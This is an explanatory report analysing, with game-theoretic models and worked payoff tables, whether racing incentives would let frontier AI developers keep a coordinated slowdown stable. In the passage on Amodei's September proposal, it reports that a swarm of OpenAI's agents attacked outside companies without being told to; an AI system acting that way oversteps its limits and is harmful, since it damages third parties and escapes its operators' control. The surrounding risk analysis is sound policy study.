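# Whether Racing Incentives Make a Coordinated Slowdown of AI Development Stable

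## What a slowdown agreement asks, and when it counts as stable

A slowdown agreement is a voluntary or binding arrangement between companies or states under which several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) advance their systems' capabilities more slowly than each would alone. Whether such an agreement would hold is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists have studied a similar problem since the late 1970s by modeling firms racing for a patent.

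At Davos in January 2026, someone on a panel asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. He answered, "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In a separate session, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, said he would prefer that too. According to the World Economic Forum transcript of that session, Amodei thought AI might surpass people at everything within one or two years, and wished he had the five to ten that Hassabis expected. When the chair pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable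 agreement" with them. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work it out if the competition were only between the two of them.

Hassabis accepted a universal pause, while Amodei accepted a slower timetable. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes them as if they had answered the same question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but argued that developers had to slow down.

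### From remarks to proposals

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. Claude, the company's model, was by then writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase. The company added a conditional commitment, or something close to one: it expected that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. (The frontier is the capability level of the most advanced developer.)

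On July 28 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that had 1,324 signatures by August 2 (Willison, 2026). Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the statement in similar terms, saying that the need to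 pace might come "at some point in the future" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

By September, Amodei thought the time to slow AI development had come. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Altman, of OpenAI, and Musk backed the call on September 12. According to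 *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Four days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split in the industry.

### What a party gives up

Racing means developing AI as fast as a party can. Pacing means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work advances, and a pause means stopping development. Amodei proposes pacing. Companies would keep training models but take the time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

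An agreement requires a party to forgo progress and to let others check that it has done so. Amodei wants evaluators to have the same access as an employee, and to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic's June text adds that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A breach is a secret or open return to a faster speed than the agreement allows, but nobody can say what would count as one until the parties have settled such terms.

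Anthropic acknowledges the temptation to break such an agreement, since training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and a developer that continued while the others paused could take the lead. The lead here means the capability gap between the developer in front and the next.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Two developers, A and B, can each pace or race. A payoff is a number that sums up how good an outcome is for a party, counting everything, including profit, security, prestige and the chance of disaster. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each pair.

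| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A party's best response is the choice that leaves it best off, given what the other party does. If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore A's best response whatever B does, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own. In this game, known as the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race, although both would prefer that both pace.

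If only the payoff from racing against a rival who paces changes, from 4 to 2, perhaps because the lone racer still runs most of the risk of disaster, then the best response to pacing is now to pace, while the best response to racing is still to race. The parties face a coordination problem with two equilibria, one good and one bad, and which one they end up in depends on what each expects the other to do.

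Real developers choose repeatedly, which can make restraint stable even with the payoffs in the original table. Suppose each side paces until the other races, and from then on always races. Whether a breach is worthwhile then depends on how much a party discounts later payoffs. If it values a payoff next year at a fraction *d* of the same payoff this year, keeping the agreement forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). A breach is worth 4 in the first year and 1 in every year after, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Keeping the agreement is at least as good whenever *d* is one third or more. At *d* = 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and a breach is worth 13.

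That margin is comfortable only if the rival notices the breach within the year and a year's head start does not decide the race.

It also assumes that the rival would carry out its threat. With these payoffs it would, since racing against a racer yields 1 and pacing yields 0. But suppose the technology has become so dangerous that when both race, each gets −2. A party facing a racer now does better to keep pacing and get 0. Its threat to race is empty, and a rival that knows this can breach the agreement without fear of retaliation. A race can therefore be so dangerous that the threat of it no longer deters a breach. Game theorists exclude empty threats by looking for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which every strategy is a best response from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach.

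The same kind of reasoning can also favor restraint. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance at equal speed until each decides to stop. At some level of danger, a firm would rather stop than continue, even if its rival's technology stayed where it was. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see this and stop too, purely out of self-interest. As long as each firm sees the other's decision immediately, neither goes beyond that level in any equilibrium of the model.

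### Hazard rates and patent races

Such models represent the danger as a hazard rate, or hazard, which is the rate per unit of time at which a disaster that harms every party would occur, given that it has not yet occurred. At a constant hazard of 5% a year, the chance of getting through ten years is about 61%. A hazard lowers the value of a party's future income in the same way as a higher discount rate. An income of 1 a year for ever, discounted at 5% a year, is worth 20 today. With a permanent 5% hazard of losing everything, it is worth 10.

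In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop, and they keep earning from what they have already built. With the figures just given, a joint stop would double the value of their existing business. A firm that stops alone gets no such benefit, because the hazard depends only on the leading firm. It faces the same danger as before and also falls behind.

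Economists' older models of races leave out the risk of disaster. In a patent race, several firms spend money on the same invention, and the first to succeed gets the patent. Suppose the patent is worth 100, a laboratory costs 10, and every laboratory is equally likely to succeed first. Two firms with one laboratory each have even odds. If one firm builds a second laboratory, its chance of winning rises to two thirds, which adds nearly 17 to its expected winnings at a cost of 10. The other firm then has the same reason to build a second. Once it does, the odds are even again and both firms are 10 poorer, though the public probably gets the invention sooner. This race is winner-take-all, meaning the first to succeed gets nearly the whole prize. If the prize were shared, a second laboratory would add less to a firm's expected winnings.

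In the early models, from 1979 and 1980, each firm chose its spending once. From 1983, economists began to let firms watch one another's progress and respond, so a firm that fell behind might get discouraged or leap ahead. Fudenberg and Koh add the risk of a disaster that would hit both firms, so each firm's speed endangers the other. In an ordinary patent race, going too fast mostly wastes money, and the loss falls on the racers' own shareholders.

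### Three questions about a slowdown

A slowdown agreement raises three separate questions: whether all the parties would be better off if all slowed down, whether each would keep to a slowdown once it had begun, and whether they could get from racing to slowing. A yes to any one of these leaves the other two open, though public discussion tends to treat them as one question.

The remarks at Davos concern only the first question, which compares the 3 a developer gets from a joint slowdown with the 1 it gets from a race. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely say that it wishes everyone would slow down. But a developer that is nearly certain of winning might expect 3.5 from the race, and would then refuse an agreement that gave it 3. A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei, who wants to slow down, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

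An agreement is stable, or self-enforcing, when each party prefers to keep it as long as it expects the others to keep it, with no outside enforcer. This doesn't require goodwill. An agreement between companies that holds only because a government would fine the first to break it is not stable in this sense, however well it works, because it depends on the government remaining willing to levy fines. Expectations matter because a party that would gladly slow down alongside its rivals may still race if it merely suspects they won't slow down, which is why Anthropic made its own offer conditional on verification.

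A stable agreement doesn't help parties who never reach it. In both versions of the table, it is an equilibrium for both parties to race, and whoever slows down first sees their payoff drop from 1 to 0. The employees described this predicament in *Pacing the Frontier*, and some of them saw the statement itself as a partial remedy. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, meaning that everyone knows this, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Fudenberg and Koh's results also bear most directly on this third question, because a firm in their model can never restart once it has stopped and so can't be tempted to resume in secret after a joint stop.

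Separating the questions shows how little the public statements settle. Transformer described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the July statement in the same terms. Their evidence is that developers would like everyone to slow down but are afraid to do it alone. That is equally true in the second version of the table, where an agreement to pace would be stable.

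Anyone judging a proposed slowdown therefore has facts to collect, and it helps to take them in this order:

1. The game: what each party would do if it were sure that the others had slowed down.
2. The prize: how much more the first to arrive would get than the second.
3. The competitors: how many there are, and how large the gaps between them.
4. The risk: how high the hazard is, how it grows as the frontier advances, and whether the parties agree about it.
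5. The information: what each party can see of its rivals' capabilities, and how long a breach would go unnoticed and unanswered.
6. The available measures: what governments or the parties themselves could do to make restraint pay.

This report discusses the measures last because each one addresses a particular problem. Inspectors can save an agreement between parties that would comply if they were confident the others would too, but they can do much less when a party would gain by breaking the agreement openly.

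## Decide whether the parties face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem

Whether the parties face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem depends mainly on the answers to two questions. If its rival slows, does a party do better by racing alone or by slowing too? If its rival races, does the party do better by racing too or by slowing alone? When the parties are alike, these answers are nearly enough to identify the game. Slowing here can mean anything from pacing to a full pause.

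| Best reply to a rival who slows | Best reply to a rival who races | Game | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma | Both race |
| Slow | Race | Stag hunt | Both slow, or both race |
| Race | Slow | Chicken | One races, the other slows |
| Slow | Slow | Harmony | Both slow |

A prisoner's dilemma also requires that both parties prefer a joint slowdown to a race. If they prefer the race, they have no reason to agree to a slowdown, and game theorists call the game deadlock. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for example, two players each earn 2 per round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely, so their only reason to hold back is the risk that builds up over the whole race.

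The stag hunt is the coordination problem that matters most here. In the Rousseau parable it is named after, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong (Fortune, 2026) call global AI competition a stag hunt because countries could gain so much by cooperating on policy, governance and trade. That argument doesn't apply to a slowdown, where the reason to cooperate is mainly a shared danger.

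### A worked example

Suppose two equally capable developers are competing to build a technology worth 100 to whoever finishes first and 10 to the other. A disaster during development leaves both with 0. The chance of disaster is 5% if both slow down and *p* if one or both race. If no disaster occurs, developers moving at the same speed are equally likely to win, and one that races against a slow rival always wins.

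If both slow and there is no disaster, each can expect the average of 100 and 10, which is 55. Multiplying by the 95% chance of avoiding disaster gives an expected payoff of 52.25. The other payoffs are calculated the same way. All are for A, and B's mirror them.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 52.25 | 10(1 − *p*) |
| A races | 100(1 − *p*) | 55(1 − *p*) |

If B races, A gets 55 by racing and 10 by slowing. Both payoffs are multiplied by the same chance of survival, because B has already created the danger and A's restraint would not reduce it. Racing is therefore better for A at any *p* short of certain disaster.

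If B slows, A gets 100(1 − *p*) by racing and 52.25 by slowing, so racing is better for A until *p* reaches 47.75%. If both race, each gets 55(1 − *p*), which is less than the 52.25 each gets from a joint slowdown once *p* exceeds 5%. The game is therefore a deadlock when *p* is below 5%, a prisoner's dilemma between 5% and about 48%, and a stag hunt above that.

At a *p* of 20%, racing alone is worth 80, far more than the 52.25 from slowing together, so a promise to slow down would do little by itself. At 60%, racing alone is worth only 40, so a developer that trusted its rival to slow down would do the same out of self-interest.

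The upper boundary is so high because the winner gets much more than the loser. If the winner gets 60 and the loser 50, the average is still 55, so slowing together is still worth 52.25. But racing alone is then worth only 60(1 − *p*), and the upper boundary drops to about 13%. Two analysts who agree that racing carries a 20% risk can therefore disagree about which game the parties face because they disagree about how much more the winner gets.

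The parties can also disagree about *p*, and each acts on its own estimate. With the original prizes, if A puts *p* at 20% and B puts it at 60%, A races whatever B does. B would prefer to slow down with A, but if it knows A's estimate, it races too.

### If a second racer adds to the danger

The example assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that each racer independently causes a disaster with probability *p*. A race between two developers then ends safely with probability (1 − *p*)², and a developer facing a racer can reduce the danger by staying slow.

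With prizes of 100 and 10, this hardly matters. Racing remains the best reply to a rival that races until *p* reaches about 82%, because the second prize is so much smaller than the first. With prizes of 60 and 50, racing stops being the best reply when *p* reaches about 9%. Between 9% and 13%, the game is chicken. Each developer would race if the other slowed down but slow down if the other raced, so a joint slowdown isn't stable. Above 13%, each does best to slow down whatever the other does, so they have no coordination problem.

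Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result in a different way. They model two states that can either race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in practically every domain) or pause. They assume that the winner loses control of its AI 15% of the time if it raced and never if it paused. Pausing while the other state races therefore has some value, because the state that paused may still win.

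When two equally capable states compete for a winner-take-all prize, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas imply that the race becomes a stag hunt once a disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced. But the formulas also give the state that pauses an 18% chance of winning, which might be reasonable for a state that only tests its systems more carefully than its rival does but is hard to believe for one that has stopped development.

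### The dispute over the AI race

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a baseline or an accelerated speed. AGI here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The first country to build it gets *A* and the second gets *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

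Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from one half to 1 − *x*. This raises its expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but accelerating also lowers it by *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c* and a coordination problem if it is smaller. The report's title covers only one of these two cases.

If the prizes are again 100 and 10, and the slower country wins one time in five, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 90, or 27. At any cost between 27 and 90, the model therefore has a coordination problem, but comparing the cost with the whole gap of 90 between first and second place would make it look like a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues could lead readers to make that mistake when they sum up their result as a contest between the benefits of being first and the risks.

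In this model, too, a country's best reply to a rival that accelerates is always to accelerate, because *c* is the same whether one country races or both do, and so drops out of the comparison. The paper describes chicken as unrealistic for AGI, since in the model it would require, among other things, that going slower make a country more likely to win. That conclusion depends on the fixed cost. If a second racer raised *c* by more than 27, the best reply to a racer would be to keep to the baseline, even though that would make losing likely. The paper lists the fixed cost among the model's limitations and says that changing it would change the game.

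Others assume a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-shot version between the United States and China, in which each sabotages the other in equilibrium. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development meets five conditions for a "structural tragedy", one of which is that defecting pays more than cooperating. He cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on governing such weapons. But players in a stag hunt also race if they expect each other to, so we can't tell from an arms race alone which game the parties are playing.

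In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a table they attribute to advocates of racing and change it one cell at a time.

| Outcome for a party | Starting value | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting the winner's advantage | After counting the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
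| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slows alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so their size doesn't matter. Counting the risks of a race makes mutual racing worse, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. That changes only when they lower the payoff for racing alone to match the payoff for slowing together, arguing that the first to build AGI may not be able to dominate everyone else. Finally, they raise the payoff for slowing together, which breaks the tie and makes the game a stag hunt.

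So the danger of catastrophe, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first argument, does not help change the game. This seems to be a mistake that weakens their own case. They also write that most of the risks are already present when only one side races. If so, the lone racer's payoff of 4 should have fallen along with the payoff of 2, and a large enough risk would have produced the stag hunt by itself, as it does in the worked example.

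*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an August essay by a philosophy teacher, correctly places the risk of losing control in the outcomes where someone builds superintelligence. If nobody builds it, each side gets 0. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if it keeps control of its AI and loses *D* if it doesn't. Building alone is then worse than a joint pause once the chance of losing control exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if *D* equals *W*, 10% if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1% if *D* is ninety-nine times *W*.

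The worked example fits the same formula. Each party gets 52.25 by slowing together, so winning alone is a gain of 47.75 and disaster is a loss of 52.25, and the boundary is again 47.75%. If disaster counted as −400 instead of 0, slowing together would be worth 32.25, because it also carries some risk of disaster, and the boundary would fall to about 14%.

The essay's claim that the boundary doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose holds for a pause in which nobody wins, but not for a slowdown that still ends with a winner and a loser. In that case, the value of slowing together depends partly on what the loser gets. Raising the loser's prize from 10 to 50 while leaving the winner's at 100 would lower the boundary from about 48% to about 29%.

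The essay concludes that the heads of the leading laboratories should, on their own views, think an agreement with China is possible, since Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of disaster at 10% or more. Those estimates alone don't support the conclusion. At 10%, a pause is a stag hunt only for someone who thinks disaster is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, and the essay doesn't show that either man thinks so. A commenter pointed out that winning quickly might allow an individual leader to live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which would make *W* very high for that leader.

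Each of these models can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem, depending on the payoffs for racing alone and for slowing together. Disagreement about those payoffs comes down to how much a head start is worth, how likely a lone racer is to cause a disaster, and how bad the disaster would be. If the risk is around 10%, as some leading developers estimate, modest changes in those judgments are enough to turn one game into the other. Anyone who claims that the AI race is or isn't a prisoner's dilemma should therefore state the numbers they are assuming.

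### Two common errors

One error is to treat a rival's victory as if it were as bad as losing control of AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) shows how this can make building superintelligence seem safer than holding back. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If Chinese dominance is as bad as losing control, then building is the lesser risk.

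Now suppose that China would also lose control a tenth of the time, and that living under its dominance would be a third as bad as losing control. Holding back then carries a 2% chance of disaster and an 18% chance of dominance, which together are as bad as an 8% chance of disaster. The recommendation reverses. (Both calculations ignore any gain from winning.)

The same mistake moves the boundary in the worked example. A party whose payoff after a rival's victory would be 50, but who records it as 0, will think it is in a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reaches 52.5%, when the true threshold is 13%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) avoids the confusion by listing separately the dangers of being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war and losing control of AI. A state may still decide that being overtaken is nearly as bad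 as losing control of AI, but it should have to argue for that.

The opposite error is to assume that parties facing a coordination problem will coordinate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest, yet in their final table a party whose rival races still gets a payoff of 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. They decline to say what a party should do if its rival were certain to race, replying that no rival is certain to race and that a party's own restraint makes its rival less likely to do so. That may be right, but it is a claim about how rivals form expectations, and the table provides no evidence for it.

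Even when the game is a stag hunt, slowing can require more trust than most rivals have. In the worked example with *p* at 60%, A gains 12.25 by slowing if B also slows (52.25 against 40) and loses 18 if B races (4 against 22). A should therefore slow only if it thinks B is at least 18/30.25, or about 60%, likely to do the same. This threshold rises to 91% when *p* is 50%, where the game is only just a stag hunt, and falls to 22% when *p* is 80%.

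Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the essay quotes as an opponent, wrote in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be unstable because of the incentive to race ahead "and the fear that others will act on this incentive". In a stag hunt, the incentive disappears but the fear remains. The worse it is to be left behind, the more confident a party must be that the others will slow down too.

Katzke and Futerman recommend verification for this reason. Inspections don't change the payoffs, but they can assure each party that the other is cooperating, which in a stag hunt makes cooperation the better choice. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a party would still gain by racing even after inspectors confirmed that its rival had slowed down.

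## Work out what arriving first is worth

The choice of game in the worked example depended heavily on how much more the winner gets than the loser. The patent-race models show how that difference drives spending, and two recent papers combine it with a shared risk of disaster.

### Why rivals spend too much

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, imagined identical firms that each pay once, at the start, for a research program. A larger program has a higher discovery rate, meaning the chance per year of success if nobody has succeeded yet. The first firm to succeed gets a patent worth *V*, and the others get nothing. If a firm pays *x* for a discovery rate of *h*, its rivals' rates add up to *a*, and it discounts future income at rate *r*, its expected profit is

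*hV*/(*r* + *a* + *h*) − *x*

The fraction comes from adding up the firm's discounted chance of winning over all dates *t*. At date *t*, the race is still open with probability *e*^(−(*a* + *h*)*t*), the firm then wins at rate *h*, and discounting multiplies the value of the prize by *e*^(−*rt*).

Suppose the patent is worth 100, the discount rate is 5% a year, and two firms each have a discovery rate of 0.2. Each firm's expected winnings are 44.4. If one raises its rate to 0.3, its expected winnings rise by 10.1 and its rival's fall by 8.1. The two firms together gain only 2, because the patent would arrive a little sooner, and the rest of the faster firm's gain is a transfer from its rival. The firm would still pay up to 10.1 for the faster program.

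Loury found that, for a given number of firms, each invests more than would be best for all of them, and that under some cost conditions too many firms enter. Some duplication is useful, since several attempts are more likely to produce a success than one, but *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* shows that competition can lead to too much of it. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded that firms in a competitive market may do research too fast while taking too few risks in the projects they choose.

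All of this depends on the loser getting little. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) shows this with two examples. When the winner gets 0.23 and the loser nothing, each of two firms makes about twice the effort that would maximize their joint profit, and they finish in three years on average instead of nearly six. When the loser can copy the invention at once for free, so that both get 0.23, each firm makes little more than half the effort of that joint optimum, because each would rather let the other do the work.

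The switch comes where losing is worth as much as still being in the race. In Doraszelski's numbers, the two firms make exactly the effort that is best for the pair when the winner's prize is 0.158 and the loser's is 0.073. The loser then gets 46% as much as the winner, far from an equal share.

"Too much" here means too much for the firms. Doraszelski cites a study of 17 industrial innovations in which the median return was 56% to society and 25% to the innovator, so a race that is wasteful for the firms may still benefit the public. This defense of racing is weaker when developing a technology faster raises the risk of disaster.

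### When more rivals make a firm speed up

In Loury's model, each firm invests less as the number of rivals grows, although the invention still arrives sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, got the opposite result by changing how firms pay. Their firms spend at a rate of *x* a year until somebody succeeds, on top of any fixed cost *F*, so the expected profit becomes

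(*hV* − *x*)/(*r* + *a* + *h*) − *F*

When a firm pays as it goes, having more rivals lowers its expected cost as well as its expected prize. In the example above, going from a rate of 0.2 to 0.3 was worth 10.1 to a firm with one rival, but it is worth only about 7 with four such rivals. A firm that pays up front gets less for the same money, so it cuts back. A firm that pays as it goes would carry the extra spending for an average of two years against one rival but only about 11 months against four, so the expected cost of the increase falls by more than half while the benefit falls by less than a third.

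AI developers pay both up front and as they go. A data center is largely a sunk cost, as in Loury's model, while running chips on research this month instead of serving customers seems closer to the ongoing spending in Lee and Wilde's. Loury's conclusions that each firm overspends and that too many firms enter hold for both kinds of spending.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that no firm in these early models can ever pull ahead, because a firm's past research has no effect on its current chance of success.

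### What a month's head start is worth to an AI company

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the value of a head start. In the model, three laboratories begin with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and end with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time between these points the takeoff period. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, gives 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

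If they get through safely, each lab has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize. The first lab's chance of winning the prize is

*p*₁ = *e*^(−κ*T*₁) / (*e*^(−κ*T*₁) + *e*^(−κ*T*₂) + *e*^(−κ*T*₃))

where *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ are the months in which the labs finish and κ (kappa) measures how much the prize depends on speed. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a month multiplies the odds by about 1.08 and a year by about 2.5. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize. At κ = 0 the prize is a lottery, and at a very high κ the first to finish nearly always wins, so Gan's labs are well short of a winner-take-all race.

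Delay makes the labs safer because safety research continues, so the labs know more about safety when they reach each new level of capability. But delay also exposes the world for longer to the systems it already has. Gan's "value of a month" is the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period. When the labs race, the value of a month is 8.3%, meaning it cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.083. That would lower a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 73%.

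Whether a lab accepts the extra month depends on what the month costs it:

- Under a common rule, all the labs wait together and their odds of winning stay the same. The only cost is that profits come later, which the monthly discount rate *r* measures. The month is worthwhile if its value is at least *r*.
- Now let each lab choose for itself while a lottery still awards the prize. A lab that waits alone pays the same *r*, but it removes only the danger from its own systems, which is one *N*th of the total when there are *N* labs. The value of a month therefore has to reach *Nr*.
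- If the prize rewards speed, waiting alone also costs the lab some of its chance of winning. That loss is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* of its expected payoff, where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, including their businesses. Adding *r* and multiplying by *N* gives a hurdle of *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan assumes a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth half of the total. A racing lab that delays by a month then loses 0.25% to discounting and 2.5% to worse odds. Its delay removes only a third of the danger, so the lab won't wait unless a month is worth three times the combined 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

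| | Hurdle | Per month | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | *r* | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate choices, prize by lottery | *Nr* | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Separate choices, prize rewards speed | *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research. The takeoff period grows only about fourfold because computing power keeps doubling every six months and better models speed up the remaining research. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the lowest chance of catastrophe the labs could achieve would be 47%.

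A pledge to follow the common rule would not be stable in this model. At the agreed speed a month is worth 0.25%, far below the 8.3% that would persuade a single lab to wait, so each lab would speed up again. They would do so even though racing carries a 75% risk, well above the 48% at which the worked example turned into a stag hunt. The results differ because the developers in that example had only two speeds, while Gan's labs can always go slightly faster than their rivals, which improves their odds and adds only a little danger.

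### How much of the race the prize explains

Gan measures the effect of the prize by removing its reward for speed. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between 75% and the 6% risk under the common rule. But each lab also neglects the harm its speed does to the others. If every lab first takes full account of the danger from its own research, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest for the prize after that closes only 39% of the original gap.

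The order matters so much because the two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as much risk reduction from a month of delay to justify any given cost of waiting, and most of that cost is the lower odds of arriving first. Either force alone produces far less than the full race, so quoting the 91% without the 39% overstates what a change in the prize would do.

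The percentages also depend on how dangerous the race is. If racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when it is removed second. If the chance is below about 12%, the labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even if a lottery awarded the prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%, though those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but puts the full-speed risk at 10% can therefore explain why labs race without the contest for the prize.

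All these numbers are scenario inputs, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to research, then chose κ to produce that result. The calculation therefore attributes to the prize whatever discounting and the shared danger can't explain, without measuring how customers actually reward a head start.

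It would be worth measuring. Halving κ, or halving the prize's share of the total, cuts research at racing labs from 50% of computing power to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe to 49%. (The hurdle also rises with the number of labs.)

### Deploying at a loss to avoid coming second

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, revised in May 2026, considers two states close to having AGI. The first to deploy it is the leader and the other is the follower. Let *V* now be the value of AGI, *q* the chance that it is safe, *S* the follower's share of the value, *D* what each side loses in a catastrophe, and *I* the leader's cost of deploying. Their expected payoffs are

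Leader: (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

A catastrophe harms both sides equally, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Suppose *V* is 100, *q* is one half, *D* is 200, *I* is 10 and the follower gets nothing. The leader's expected value is −60 and the follower's is −100. A state that must either lead or follow would therefore rather deploy, even though it expects to lose 60.

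With these figures, leading beats following whenever AGI is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 220. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a catastrophe to 400 raises the top of the range to 420 but leaves the bottom at 20, so a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing and makes deployment irrational for the world over a wider range of AGI values.

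Tan concludes that "warning shots", meaning limited disasters that reveal the danger, won't slow the race by themselves. They raise the parties' estimates of *D*, which has no effect on the choice between leading and following. Warning shots could even speed up the race if a state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it expects its own to be safe 60% of the time and its rival's only 50%, it gains an extra 20 from going first when *D* is 200, and an extra 40 when *D* is 400. Tan makes an exception for a disaster bad enough to bring in new liability rules or a shared prize.

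This argument assumes that the rival will deploy if the state waits. Tan states this assumption when comparing the model with that of Abraham and colleagues, saying that the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. But if neither side deploys, each gets 0, which is better than −60. Deployment has a negative payoff throughout the suicide region by definition, so a state that was sure its rival would hold off would hold off too. This makes the game a stag hunt by the previous section's test, so Tan's payoffs alone don't support the conclusion that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work.

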